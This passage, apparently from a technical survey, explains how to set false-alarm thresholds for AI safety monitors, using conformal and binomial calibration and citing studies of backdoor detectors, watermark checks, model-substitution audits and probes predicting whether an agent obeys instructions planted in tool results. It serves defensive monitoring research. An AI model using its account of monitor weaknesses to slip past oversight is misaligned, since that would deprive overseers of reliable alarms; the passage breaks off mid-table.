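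The change can also go the other way. Suppose benign logits are normal with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1, so a typical benign score is 0.0025. On the logit scale, the rule sets the threshold at −3, equivalent to a score of 0.047, and 0.135% of benign cases exceed it, as expected for a normal distribution. On the original scale, the scores are strongly skewed, so the rule sets the threshold at about 0.02 and about 1.9% of benign cases exceed it, fourteen times as many.

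An operator who uses a sigma rule must also choose a scale for the scores, and this is usually whatever scale the detector outputs. Logits are often better because they have no maximum. But they may not be normally distributed, and Zhou's estimates for toxicity logits are consistent with an exponential tail.

### Replacing the mean and standard deviation

A common repair for masking replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To compute the MAD, take the distance of every score from the median and find the median of those distances. In a normal distribution half of the scores lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives an estimate of σ. The threshold is then

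τ = median + k × 1.4826 × MAD.

A single extreme score, whether from an attacker or an accident, can raise the mean and standard deviation without limit, but raising the median and MAD that way requires changing about half of the scores. In the example with ten scores of 50, the new threshold at k = 3 is 3.05, almost exactly what it would be without them, and the harmful case that scores 10 now raises an alarm.

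The MAD version still assumes that scores are normally distributed. In that example the ten oddities still exceed the threshold, so the false-positive rate is 1.1% instead of 0.135%. For skewed or heavy-tailed scores, the MAD version raises more false alarms than the original, because the extreme scores that widen the standard deviation have little effect on the MAD. At k = 3, the rate rises from 1.8% to 5.9% for an exponential distribution and from 0.69% to 2.1% for the t distribution. Cantelli's inequality doesn't apply to the MAD version, because the inequality concerns the mean and standard deviation.

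A threshold based on the MAD also depends on the scale. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 1.61, even further above the maximum score than the 1.37 given by the mean plus three standard deviations. If more than half of the benign scores are identical, as can happen when a language model states its confidence in round numbers, the MAD is zero. The threshold then equals the median, and every score above it raises an alarm.

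In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) use the MAD to find hardware faults in language models. Cosmic rays or an attacker can flip a single bit of a stored weight and ruin the model's answers. To find the damaged block (one of the model's layers), they strengthen and weaken each block's contribution and add up how much the model's error changes. They then convert each block's total into a z-score using the median and MAD of all the blocks' totals.

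Their cut-off rests on the assumption that the z-scores of healthy blocks are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tail is no heavier than a normal one. For each block this gives P(z > t) ≤ exp(−t²/2). With L blocks, the chance that any healthy one exceeds t is at most L times that, so a false-alarm rate of α per model requires

t ≥ √(2 ln(L/α)).

For 32 blocks and α = 1%, t is 4.0. Karamat and colleagues recommend a cut-off between 6 and 8 for models with 20 to 100 layers, which they describe as slightly above the bound. At a cut-off of 6, the formula gives fewer than one false alarm in two million healthy models. If the totals were instead exponentially distributed and independent, each block would have a 0.69% chance of exceeding 6, and about one healthy model in five would raise a false alarm.

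They checked for false alarms on one undamaged model with 3 billion parameters. No block exceeded even a cut-off of 3, which is evidence that the model's scores are less skewed than an exponential distribution. But they don't say how many runs they made, and repeated runs on one model reveal little about others, so the test can't confirm that the false alarm rate is as low as the formula predicts.

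### Where else language-model researchers use the rule

In many detectors the sigma rule only helps to produce the score, and something else sets the alarm. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, looked for backdoors in text classifiers. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For each neuron they computed the mean and standard deviation of its activations on clean text, and treated any activation more than three standard deviations from the mean, in either direction, as abnormal. An input is suspicious if too many of its neurons are abnormal. (Their score counts the normal neurons, so a low value raises the alarm.)

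Yi and colleagues flag an input when too many neurons fall outside the three-sigma limits, and they set that cutoff at a percentile of the scores of clean validation texts. They accepted a false-positive rate as high as 20% because a flagged input went on to a repair step instead of a refusal. If neuron activations aren't normally distributed, the limits will mark more or fewer neurons than the expected 0.27%, but this also happens with clean validation texts, so the percentile accounts for it. The tests of different multipliers measured only how well the scores separated clean from triggered inputs. The average AUROC was 0.940 for a multiplier of 2, 0.958 for 3, 0.961 for 4 and 0.920 for 5, so three had no special advantage. Min and colleagues, whose monitor divides activations by their standard deviations, also set their alarm threshold at a percentile of clean scores.

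*SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) does use the rule for its final decision. Its detector looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern that a developer puts into a model's writing so that others can later identify the text as machine-made. This watermark makes the model use certain grammatical constructions, such as the passive voice, more often. The detector measures several of these tendencies in a text, discards the weak signals and combines the rest into one score. It reports a watermark if the score is at least two standard deviations above the mean, with both figures calculated from 100 unmarked texts. An unmarked text that reaches this threshold is a false positive.

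The stated false-positive rate of about 2.3% is the share of a normal distribution above two standard deviations. It was checked only on the 100 texts that had supplied the mean and standard deviation, and was consistent to within one percentage point. A hundred texts are too few to confirm the rate that precisely, since two false alarms among them would be compatible with any true rate from 0.2% to 7%. Discarding the weak signals may also make the score lopsided, because only positive deviations remain. The error is probably modest at two standard deviations, but assuming a normal distribution would be risky at four.

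Other watermark detectors have had more thorough tests. In a common design, a secret key marks part of the vocabulary as favoured, the model uses favoured tokens more often than chance would predict, and the detector counts them. The developer can calculate the mean and standard deviation for unmarked text from probability theory, without calibration data. Because the count is a sum over many tokens, it should be nearly normally distributed, which makes this about the best case for a sigma rule.

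*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) ran a million tests per setting on natural text and found false-positive rates far above the theoretical ones. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found a smaller excess and traced much of it to repeated phrases. The theory treats tokens as independent, but a repeated phrase contributes the same favoured tokens each time. Counting each phrase once brought the measured rates close to the predicted ones. For short texts, a false-positive rate of 0.1% still required a z-score threshold near 4. Under a normal distribution, 3.09 would be enough, and a threshold of 4 would give a rate about thirty times lower.

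An error in the assumed spread changes the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is further from the mean. *ByteMark* (2026) compared predicted and measured false-positive rates on five collections of human writing at z-scores of 2, 3 and 4, and most agreed well. Where the true spread was larger than assumed, the detector flagged 5.1% and 4.0% of texts at a z-score of 2, instead of the predicted 2.28%. If the scores are otherwise normal, a standard deviation 22% larger than assumed would explain the 5.1%. The same 22% would multiply the false-positive rate by about 17 at a z-score of 4, compared with about 2 at a z-score of 2. This kind of error can arise just because an operator's traffic becomes more varied after calibration.

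A few hundred texts are too few to test whether a high threshold gives the false-positive rate that a normal distribution predicts. In *TANGO* (2026), a watermark detector with a threshold of 4 flagged none of 500 natural texts. That result is compatible with any false-positive rate up to about 0.6%, nearly 200 times the 0.003% that a normal distribution predicts. The paper sensibly advises developers to set the threshold again for each new model, using unwatermarked text.

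*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a theoretical threshold can be from a measured one. Its audit tests whether a company that sells access to a language model secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. The audit scores 200 responses by how surprising each would be if the advertised model had written it, standardizes the scores, and counts those above 3. If honest responses were normal and independent, the average count would be 0.27, and an auditor willing to falsely accuse 5% of honest companies could make an accusation at a count of two.

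Mei and colleagues instead generated responses from the advertised models under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different sampling settings and repetition penalties. For each configuration, they found the number of surprising responses that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, then used the largest of these numbers as the limit. The limit was 5, 7 or 8, depending on the model and the type of request, so an accusation requires at least six surprising responses. Part of the difference from the normal prediction comes from variation among honest configurations rather than the shape of the scores within any one configuration. With the measured limits, the highest false-alarm rate among the 26 ordinary honest services was 6.9%.

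## What do quantile and conformal thresholds guarantee, and how much data do they need?

A quantile threshold requires no assumptions about the shape of the benign score distribution. With 1,000 calibration scores and a false-positive budget α of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score.

This threshold produces slightly too many false alarms on new cases. If all scores differ, a new benign score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, and it raises an alarm if it lands in the top 11. The false-positive rate therefore averages 11/1,001, or 1.10%. With only 100 calibration scores, the threshold is the second-highest score and the average rate is 2/101, or 1.98%, almost twice the intended 1%.

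Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the problem to noise, since the share of calibration scores above a threshold is only an estimate of the true share. An operator who takes the lowest threshold that seems to meet the budget will tend to pick one whose estimated share is too low. They correct for this by aiming for a slightly smaller share of calibration scores above the threshold, α − (1 − α)/n instead of α, where n is the number of calibration scores. This gives the conformal threshold.

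### The conformal threshold

The usual way to derive it starts from the rank of the new case. If the new case has score s, its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

and the detector raises an alarm when p ≤ α. If four of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as s, then p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, which is low enough for an alarm with a 1% budget. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use this rule to set alarms for phishing detectors. They warn that p is not the probability that an email is phishing (nor is it the probability that the email is harmless). It only describes how the email's score ranks among those of legitimate emails.

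The operator can apply the same rule without computing p-values by raising an alarm when s exceeds the r-th highest calibration score, where r is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 1,000 scores and a 1% budget, r is 10, so the correction raises the threshold from the eleventh-highest score to the tenth. With 999 scores, the threshold is the tenth-highest score with or without the correction.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) points out that a small calibration set limits how small a p-value can get. With n calibration cases, even a case that outscores all of them has a p-value of 1/(n + 1). A detector with a 1% false-alarm budget therefore needs at least 99 calibration cases before it can raise any alarm, and one with a 0.01% budget needs at least 9,999.

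### Why the tail's shape doesn't matter

The conformal threshold keeps the average false-positive rate at or below α if the calibration cases and the future benign case are exchangeable. The proof uses only the ranks of their scores.

The conformal p-value of a future benign score is the share of all n + 1 scores (the n calibration scores and the future score itself) that are at least as high as it. Each calibration score has a share defined the same way. If k of the n + 1 scores have a share of at most α, the lowest of these k has a share of at least k/(n + 1), because all k scores are at least as high as it. Its share is also at most α, so k is at most α(n + 1).

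In any collection of n + 1 scores, at most a fraction α have a share of α or less. Under exchangeability, the future case is equally likely to be any member of the collection, so the chance that it has one of those scores and raises a false alarm is at most α.

The proof doesn't use the distances between scores, so the guarantee holds for normal, exponential and power-law tails. If no two scores are equal, the average false-positive rate is exactly r/(n + 1), and the gap between this rate and the budget is less than 1/(n + 1).

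Exchangeability can fail even if the traffic never changes. If the detector was trained on the calibration cases, it may score them lower than new benign cases, which would make the threshold too low. Using the calibration set to choose the better of two detectors also voids the guarantee. Bista and colleagues advise operators to finish any update to the detector before collecting new benign cases, scoring them with the updated version and recomputing the threshold.

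### Ties

The proof allows for tied scores, but ties can push the false-positive rate well below the budget. Suppose that four of 999 benign calibration cases score 1.00, another 20 score 0.95, and the rest score lower. A new case that scores 1.00 has a p-value of 0.5%, and one that scores 0.95 has a p-value of 2.5%. Only a score of 1.00 raises an alarm, whether the budget is 1% or 2%.

Detectors that output round-number scores have this problem. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing, the models gave only 11 and 10 different values, respectively. A fine-tuned BERT classifier gave 1,176.

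An operator can use the whole false-positive budget by breaking ties at random. In the example, the rule would flag every case that scores 1.00 and about 29% of those that score 0.95, chosen at random. The average false-positive rate would then be exactly 1%. But two people who sent the same message could get different treatment. Bista and colleagues keep their rule deterministic so that the same email always gets the same result.

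The alarm must also require a score strictly above the threshold. The tenth-highest calibration score in the example is 0.95, and raising an alarm at 0.95 or more would flag 24 of the 999 benign cases, or 2.4%. Gao's saved threshold file originally specified "at or above". Correcting it changed no test decisions, because no test score equalled a threshold.

### An unlucky calibration set

The conformal guarantee holds on average over both calibration sets and future cases, but an operator usually has only one calibration set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, imagine a company that buys an expensive collection of clean examples and builds a detector from it. The guarantee keeps the average false-positive rate across companies with different collections within budget. This company's own rate could exceed the budget for as long as it uses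 the threshold.

If benign scores are continuous and independent draws from one distribution, it is possible to calculate how far the actual rate may stray. The false-positive rate of the r-th highest calibration score exceeds some value q when fewer than r calibration scores fall in the top share q of the true distribution. The number that fall there follows a binomial distribution, so

P(false-positive rate > q) = P(Binomial(n, q) ≤ r − 1).

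Equivalently, the false-positive rate follows a Beta(r, n − r + 1) distribution with mean r/(n + 1). The conformal guarantee limits only this mean. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains, the tail of the Beta distribution gives the chance of a bad calibration set.

With 999 calibration scores and a 1% budget, the rate follows Beta(10, 990). Its average is 1%, but it is between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets, and above 1% for 46% of them. The table shows how more data narrows the range for the same budget.

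| Calibration cases | Threshold | Range for 95% of calibration sets | Chance that the rate exceeds 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Highest score | 0.03% to 3.7% | 22% |
| 999 | 10th highest | 0.5% to 1.7% | 7% |
| 9,999 | 100th highest | 0.8% to 1.2% | Below 0.01% |

The precision depends mainly on r. The standard deviation of the false-positive rate is roughly 1/√r of its mean, which is 32% when the threshold is the tenth-highest benign score and 10% when it is the hundredth-highest. Keeping the same relative precision at a tenth of the target false-positive rate therefore requires ten times as many benign cases.

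General advice about sample size may not suit very low target error rates. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration cases, based on an example with a target of 10%, where the actual rate usually falls between 8% and 12%. With 1,000 cases and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the actual rate could be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.37%.

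### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

An operator who wants confidence in one particular threshold can set it higher. The binomial formula shows how much higher. For a false-positive budget α and an accepted failure probability δ, take the largest r that satisfies

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r − 1) ≤ δ

and use the r-th highest calibration score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set will then give a threshold whose false-positive rate is at most α. Statisticians have known this as a tolerance limit since the 1940s. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, applies it to detectors that look for defects in manufactured goods, and gives a short proof that also covers ties.

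For 999 scores, a 1% budget and 95% confidence, r is 5, so the threshold rises from the tenth-highest score to the fifth-highest and the average false-positive rate falls to 0.5%. A larger calibration set gives the same confidence with a smaller reduction in the average rate. With 9,999 scores, the threshold rises from the 100th-highest score to the 84th-highest, and the average rate falls only to 0.84%.

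The smallest usable calibration set is one whose highest score can serve as the threshold. That threshold is too low only if all n scores miss the top share α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| False-positive budget | Minimum for any alarm under the conformal rule | Minimum for 95% confidence | Minimum for 99% confidence |
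|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Being 95% confident that a threshold meets a small false-alarm budget α requires about 3/α benign cases. Deng had 150 normal images for calibration, enough for a budget of 1.98% but no smaller. Even setting the threshold at the highest of the 150 scores gives only 78% confidence of meeting a 1% budget. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent benign units, fewer than the 29 required for a 10% budget, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

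The minimum sample of 299 benign cases gives a valid but conservative threshold, with an average false-positive rate of 1/300, or 0.33%, when 1% is allowed. The threshold also depends on a single case, the one with the highest score. If a harmful conversation with a very high score is included in the calibration set by mistake, its score becomes the threshold.

These counts are of independent alarm units, not single steps or messages. In the extreme case, 299 messages come from 30 conversations, and every message in a conversation has the same score. The operator then has only 30 independent scores, and a threshold set at the highest gives 26% confidence of meeting a 1% budget, instead of the 95% that 299 independent scores would give. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this stronger guarantee requires more than exchangeability, because the calibration quantiles must approach the true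 ones as the sample grows.

The confidence level applies to one threshold at a time. An operator who sets ten thresholds from ten separate calibration sets, each with 95% confidence, has up to a 40% chance that at least one is over budget.

### A looser bound for every threshold at once

A better-known result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, needs far more data for the same budget. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of calibration scores above any threshold differs from the true share by at most

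√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 scores and 95% confidence, the inequality's margin is 4.3 percentage points, so even if no calibration score exceeds a threshold, it guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most 4.3%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% requires at least 18,445 benign cases, compared with 299 for the binomial rule. A 0.1% limit requires about 1.8 million, because the number of cases grows with 1/α², where α is the false-positive limit, rather than with 1/α as in the binomial rule.

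The DKW inequality is loose in the tail because it allows the same error at every threshold. With 1,000 scores, the share above the median has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while the share above the true 1% threshold has a standard error of 0.3 points. But the bound holds for all thresholds at once, so an operator can choose one or more thresholds after looking at the data.

Bates and colleagues developed simultaneous bounds that are tighter in the tail than the DKW inequality. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence, their adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to about 0.46%, compared with about 4% under DKW.

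### Detectors that score a growing output

Schirmer and colleagues set the threshold of their step-by-step monitor using conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of the probability of an error. Their loss for a safe output is 1 if any step raises an alarm and 0 if none does.

In general, the loss can be any number from 0 to a maximum B, provided that raising the threshold never increases it. The operator picks the lowest threshold at which

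(n/(n + 1)) × average calibration loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term assumes that the future case has the largest possible loss, B. Suppose the operator instead knew the future case's true loss and chose the lowest threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below α. This ideal threshold would be no higher than the one from the formula, because the true loss is at most B. By exchangeability, the future case's expected loss at the ideal threshold is at most α. Raising the threshold to the formula's value can't increase the loss, so the expected loss there is also at most α.

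With Schirmer and colleagues' loss, this procedure gives the same result as a conformal threshold on each output's highest score. Risk control is more useful when some false alarms are worse than others. For example, the loss could be the share of a harmless reply that the user never receives. An alarm after a tenth of the reply would then have a loss of 0.9, and one near the end would have a loss near 0.

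Recorded outputs are enough to calibrate the chance of at least one alarm, even if an alarm would have stopped the model or changed what it did next. This works because monitoring doesn't change the output until the first alarm. The total number of alarms is harder to calibrate, because the first alarm can change everything that follows.

Some losses go up and down as the threshold rises. For example, when a cheap detector refers cases to a more accurate one, raising the referral threshold prevents the second detector from overturning some correct decisions but leaves other errors uncorrected. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without the one-way condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. Its simplest fix replaces each case's loss at a given threshold with the largest loss the case would have at that threshold or any higher one. *Conformal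 Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives the resulting formula. The replacement restores the guarantee because it is never smaller than the true loss, but the threshold may be much too strict if the losses fluctuate a lot. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves a more general guarantee for stable procedures, roughly those where adding one calibration case has little effect on the resulting risk.

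### Testing several settings

Learn-then-Test gives a high-confidence guarantee and doesn't require the loss to be monotone. The operator lists candidate settings, tests the hypothesis that each one's error rate exceeds α, and certifies the settings for which the test rejects that hypothesis.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that tests the candidate settings in a fixed order and stops at the first one it can't certify. If a setting raises k false alarms on n benign cases and the false-alarm budget is α, its p-value is P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k). With 999 cases and a 1% budget, four false alarms give a p-value of 2.9%, which is low enough to certify the setting at 95% confidence, while five give 6.6%, which is too high. Because the order is fixed, each test can use the full 5% failure probability, and all the certified settings together still meet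 the budget with 95% confidence.

For a single threshold, Learn-then-Test gives almost the same answer as the binomial rule, since the lowest certified candidate lies at or just above the fifth-highest score. It is more useful when a system has several settings. In a two-stage detector, many pairs of thresholds may have the same false-positive rate but different detection rates. The operator can certify a set of pairs, then choose the one that catches the most harmful cases in separate data.

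Pona and colleagues apply the method to an activation probe that can send inputs to a larger model. A second probe predicts how much the larger model would improve the first probe's score, and the system sends the input when this prediction exceeds a threshold. The method can guarantee either a maximum share of inputs sent to the larger model or a maximum error rate. To keep the tests valid, they compare candidate settings on 30% of the calibration data and test them on the other 70%. The system can always meet a limit on the share of inputs sent by sending none, but it may be unable to meet a limit on errors, in which case the procedure returns no setting.

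### Detection, groups and real alarms

A conformal threshold can keep the false-positive rate at or below 1% on average even if the detector assigns scores at random, but that detector would catch only about 1% of harmful cases. An operator can instead calibrate the threshold on harmful examples to limit the share the detector misses. That limit holds only if future harmful cases are exchangeable with the collected ones, which is much harder to defend when attackers keep inventing new methods. A single threshold may also be unable to meet both this limit and the false-positive limit.

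The guarantee covers only the average false-positive rate over benign traffic. Suppose chemists send 5% of benign messages and have a false-positive rate of 15%. If everyone else has a rate of 0.26%, the average is still 1%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that computing a separate conformal threshold for each group gives every group the same bound. This works if the detector can tell which group a case belongs to and has enough data for each. Twenty groups with a 1% budget and 95% confidence need at least 5,980 benign cases in total. A group with no calibration cases gets an infinite threshold, so the detector never flags its members. But Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee the rate for each exact value of a continuous feature and still give useful answers.

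A false-positive rate of 1% also doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false. To limit that share on average, an operator can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of a batch of m cases from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k cases. Bates and colleagues proved that with conformal p-values from continuous scores and independent benign cases, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases is at most α, averaged over calibration sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) adds upper bounds on this share that hold simultaneously for every cut-off, so an operator can pick the cut-off after seeing the results.

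Limiting the share of alarms that are false takes more calibration data when harm is rare. Suppose a batch of a million exchanges contains 100 harmful ones, and an operator wants at most 10% of alarms to be false. The operator will flag about 100 cases, and their p-values must be no higher than about 100 × 0.1/1,000,000, or 0.001%. The smallest possible p-value with n benign calibration cases is 1/(n + 1), so the operator needs roughly 100,000 such cases, and the harmful exchanges must score higher than almost all of them.

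Because every p-value depends on the same calibration set, errors tend to occur together. Bates and colleagues found that this invalidates Fisher's combination test, a standard way to pool many p-values into a single test of whether a batch contains anything unusual. For large samples with three times as many new cases as calibration cases, a test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time raises them 20.5% of the time.

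### What a heavy tail costs

A heavy tail doesn't affect the false-positive guarantee, but it can raise the threshold above the scores of harmful cases. In the earlier example, 1% of benign scores exceed 10 with both tails, but the ideal threshold for a budget of 0.01% is 20 with the exponential tail and 40 with the power-law tail. A harmful case that scores 30 would therefore raise an alarm only on the detector with the exponential tail.

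The heavy tail also makes the threshold less predictable. To have 95% confidence of staying within a 1% false-positive budget, an operator can set the threshold at the highest of 299 benign scores. Across 95% of calibration sets, the actual false-positive rate then lies between 0.008% and 1.2% for both detectors, but the threshold lies between about 10 and 20 with the exponential tail and between about 9 and 42 with the power law. One unusual but harmless conversation can therefore greatly reduce the power-law detector's detection rate while the false-positive guarantee still holds. A larger calibration set reduces this risk because the operator can use a lower-ranked score and still stay within the budget.

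## Do thresholds keep their promised false-alarm rate in experiments?

Thresholds mostly keep their promised false-alarm rate when the scores take many different values, the calibration cases were not used to build the score, and the test cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. In published experiments where one of these conditions failed, some thresholds still met their target, but others exceeded it, by as much as fourfold. Some thresholds that kept their rate detected hardly any harm.

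### Scores with only a few values

Bista and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gathered 39,935 emails from public archives and scored them with a fine-tuned BERT classifier, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. To target a false-positive rate of 1%, they set a plain threshold using a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails and a conformal threshold using another 2,000 legitimate emails. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails.

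| Classifier | Distinct scores | False positives, plain | Detected, plain | False positives, conformal | Detected, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the 1% target for all three classifiers. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two common ways of rescaling a classifier's probabilities, made no difference to the plain thresholds for Claude and GPT-4o, because neither can separate emails with the same score.

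The conformal correction itself can explain little of Claude's improvement, because with 2,000 calibration emails it only moves the threshold from the 21st-highest score to the 20th. The 4.0% false-alarm rate is also too high to be bad luck, since it implies about 68 alarms from the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, against a budget of 17. The most likely cause is that emails scoring exactly at the plain threshold raised alarms, so a whole group of tied emails became false positives. Flagging only scores strictly above the plain quantile would probably have met the target too.

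GPT-4o's scores took ten values, which left no good cut-off for a 1% false-alarm limit. One cut-off flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and 56.4% of unwanted ones, and the next one down flagged 1.5% and 88.7%. An operator with a 1% limit therefore has to use the same cut-off as one with a 0.1% limit. Bista and colleagues say they would reject this classifier for a 1% limit.

They also tried to get finer scores by letting GPT-4o answer with some randomness and averaging three answers per email. One random answer gave 33 distinct scores and the average of three gave 105. With a conformal threshold, detection was 28.5% using one random answer and 73.2% using the average, with a false-positive rate of about 0.5% in both cases. The fair baseline is the 56.4% detected with the original, non-random scores, so tripling the number of calls gained about 17 points. Breaking ties at random gave 80.0% detection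 and 1.1% false positives, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random number.

### Alarms in the middle of a reply

Schirmer and colleagues tested whether one fixed threshold, applied at every step of a reply, could keep the false-alarm rate per reply within a limit. They set the threshold by conformal risk control, and also by a stricter method that keeps the rate within the limit with high probability over calibration sets.

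Their comparison was e-valuator, a more elaborate monitor by Sadhuka and colleagues that uses the whole history of scores. At each step t it estimates the ratio

M_t = (probability of this score history if the reply is bad) / (probability of this score history if the reply is good).

For a good reply, the expected value of the true ratio is 1 at every step. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, however long the reply is. But the true ratio is unknown, so e-valuator has to estimate it with a classifier trained for each step.

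Two of the four tests used step-by-step solutions to math problems, where a "bad" reply is a wrong answer. A separate model scored each step. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The third test used conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot, and the safety classifier Llama Guard supplied the scores. The fourth used FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges, and a classifier fine-tuned to detect harm token by token.

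Both fixed thresholds kept false alarms within the limit in every test. The basic version of e-valuator exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. A second version, which uses held-out good replies to set the cut-off on the estimated ratio, stayed within the limit. A poor estimate of the ratio does not raise the false-alarm rate if the last step is to calibrate on fresh benign cases.

The paper plots its detection rates but doesn't list the numbers. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate figures for a false-alarm limit of 20%. The last two columns show how much of a bad reply had appeared, on average, when the alarm went off.

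| Test | Detected, fixed threshold | Detected, e-valuator | Alarm point, fixed threshold | Alarm point, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |

The fixed threshold's early alarms on harmful conversations are weaker evidence of speed than they look, because each monitor's average covers only the conversations it caught, and e-valuator caught many more. If those extra conversations became recognizable only near the end, they would make e-valuator's average later even if it was just as fast on the rest. On the mathematics problems, where the two caught similar numbers, the fixed threshold's alarms were 5 to 9 points earlier. An operator who can undo a harmful reply afterwards might still prefer the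 monitor that catches more of them.

The choice of score mattered more than the choice of rule. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate scoring model for Mistral's solutions with Mistral's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation. With the false-alarm limit set at about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to about 50%. They also calibrated a threshold on bad replies to limit the share that the monitor missed. That limit held, but when it was tight, the monitor stopped many good replies.

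### Calibration data that helped build the score

The activation monitor by Min and colleagues exceeded its target false-alarm rate in almost every case. It measures how a model's activations change from each layer to the next and raises an alarm when the pattern is unusual. They set its threshold at the score that 10% of 200 clean texts exceeded, then tested it on 56 models with hidden backdoors. The average false-positive rate was 12.5% on the versions of Llama-3-8B, 14.8% on Gemma-2-9B, 15.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and 15.7% on Qwen2.5-14B. The monitor missed few attacks, between 0.7% and 4.2% on average, excluding two models whose backdoors also fired on clean text.

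Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the small sample. With 200 texts, a rate of 10% has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or 2.1 percentage points. Both the threshold and the measured rate come from about 200 texts, so the combined error is about 3.0 points, and a single result of 15% would not be unusual. But noise should put about half of the results below 10%, and 53 of the 56 were above it. If the models shared calibration texts, the results aren't independent and this count overstates the evidence. However, the monitor also exceeded 10% on models without backdoors, with false-positive rates of 13% to 22% in the jailbreak tests and 13% to 19% in tests with malicious instructions hidden in emails and code. The lack of a small-sample correction explains only about 0.4 points of the excess, since a threshold set at the 21st-highest of 200 scores has an average false-positive rate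 of 21/201, or 10.4%.

A more likely cause is that the calibration texts were also used to define what counts as normal. Min and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out each text in turn before scoring it, but by their description they re-estimated only the last step, which combines the layers. The mean and standard deviation of every activation dimension still came from all 200 texts. Each text pulls these estimates slightly towards itself, so it looks more normal than a new text would.

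The size of this effect depends on how strongly the dimensions are correlated. If activations are normally distributed, the squared distance of a new text at one layer is on average about 2% larger than that of a calibration text. With 4,096 independent dimensions, squared distances would have a standard deviation of only 2.2% of their mean, so new texts would score almost one standard deviation higher. In real activations the dimensions are correlated, so the distances vary more and the 2% difference matters less. The monitor combines 28 to 48 such distances. A simpler version that used only one layer had an average false-positive rate of 12.1% across the four model families, compared with 14.5% for the full version. This difference is consistent with the overshoot growing with the number of quantities estimated from the same texts.

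Setting the threshold on fresh clean texts, used for nothing else, would remove the bias. If the overshoot then disappeared, sampling noise was not its main cause.

### Too little data, poor separation or failed transfer

Gao separates three reasons an alarm may perform poorly, and more calibration data fixes only some of them. There may be too few benign cases to set a threshold with the required confidence. Harmful and benign scores may overlap so much that no threshold within the false-alarm budget catches enough harmful cases. Or the threshold may fail to transfer because benign cases score differently in deployment than in the calibration set.

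Gao tested activation probes on four tasks: recognizing prompts about high-stakes situations, and predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent would obey instructions planted in a tool result, and whether a browser agent would fail its task. "Detected" in the table means the share of high-stakes prompts, refusals, obeyed instructions and failed tasks that raised an alarm, whether or not they were harmful. Gao set each threshold with the binomial rule, for 95% confidence of staying within the budget.

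| Setting | Benign calibration cases | AUROC | False positives / detected, 5% budget | False positives / detected, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
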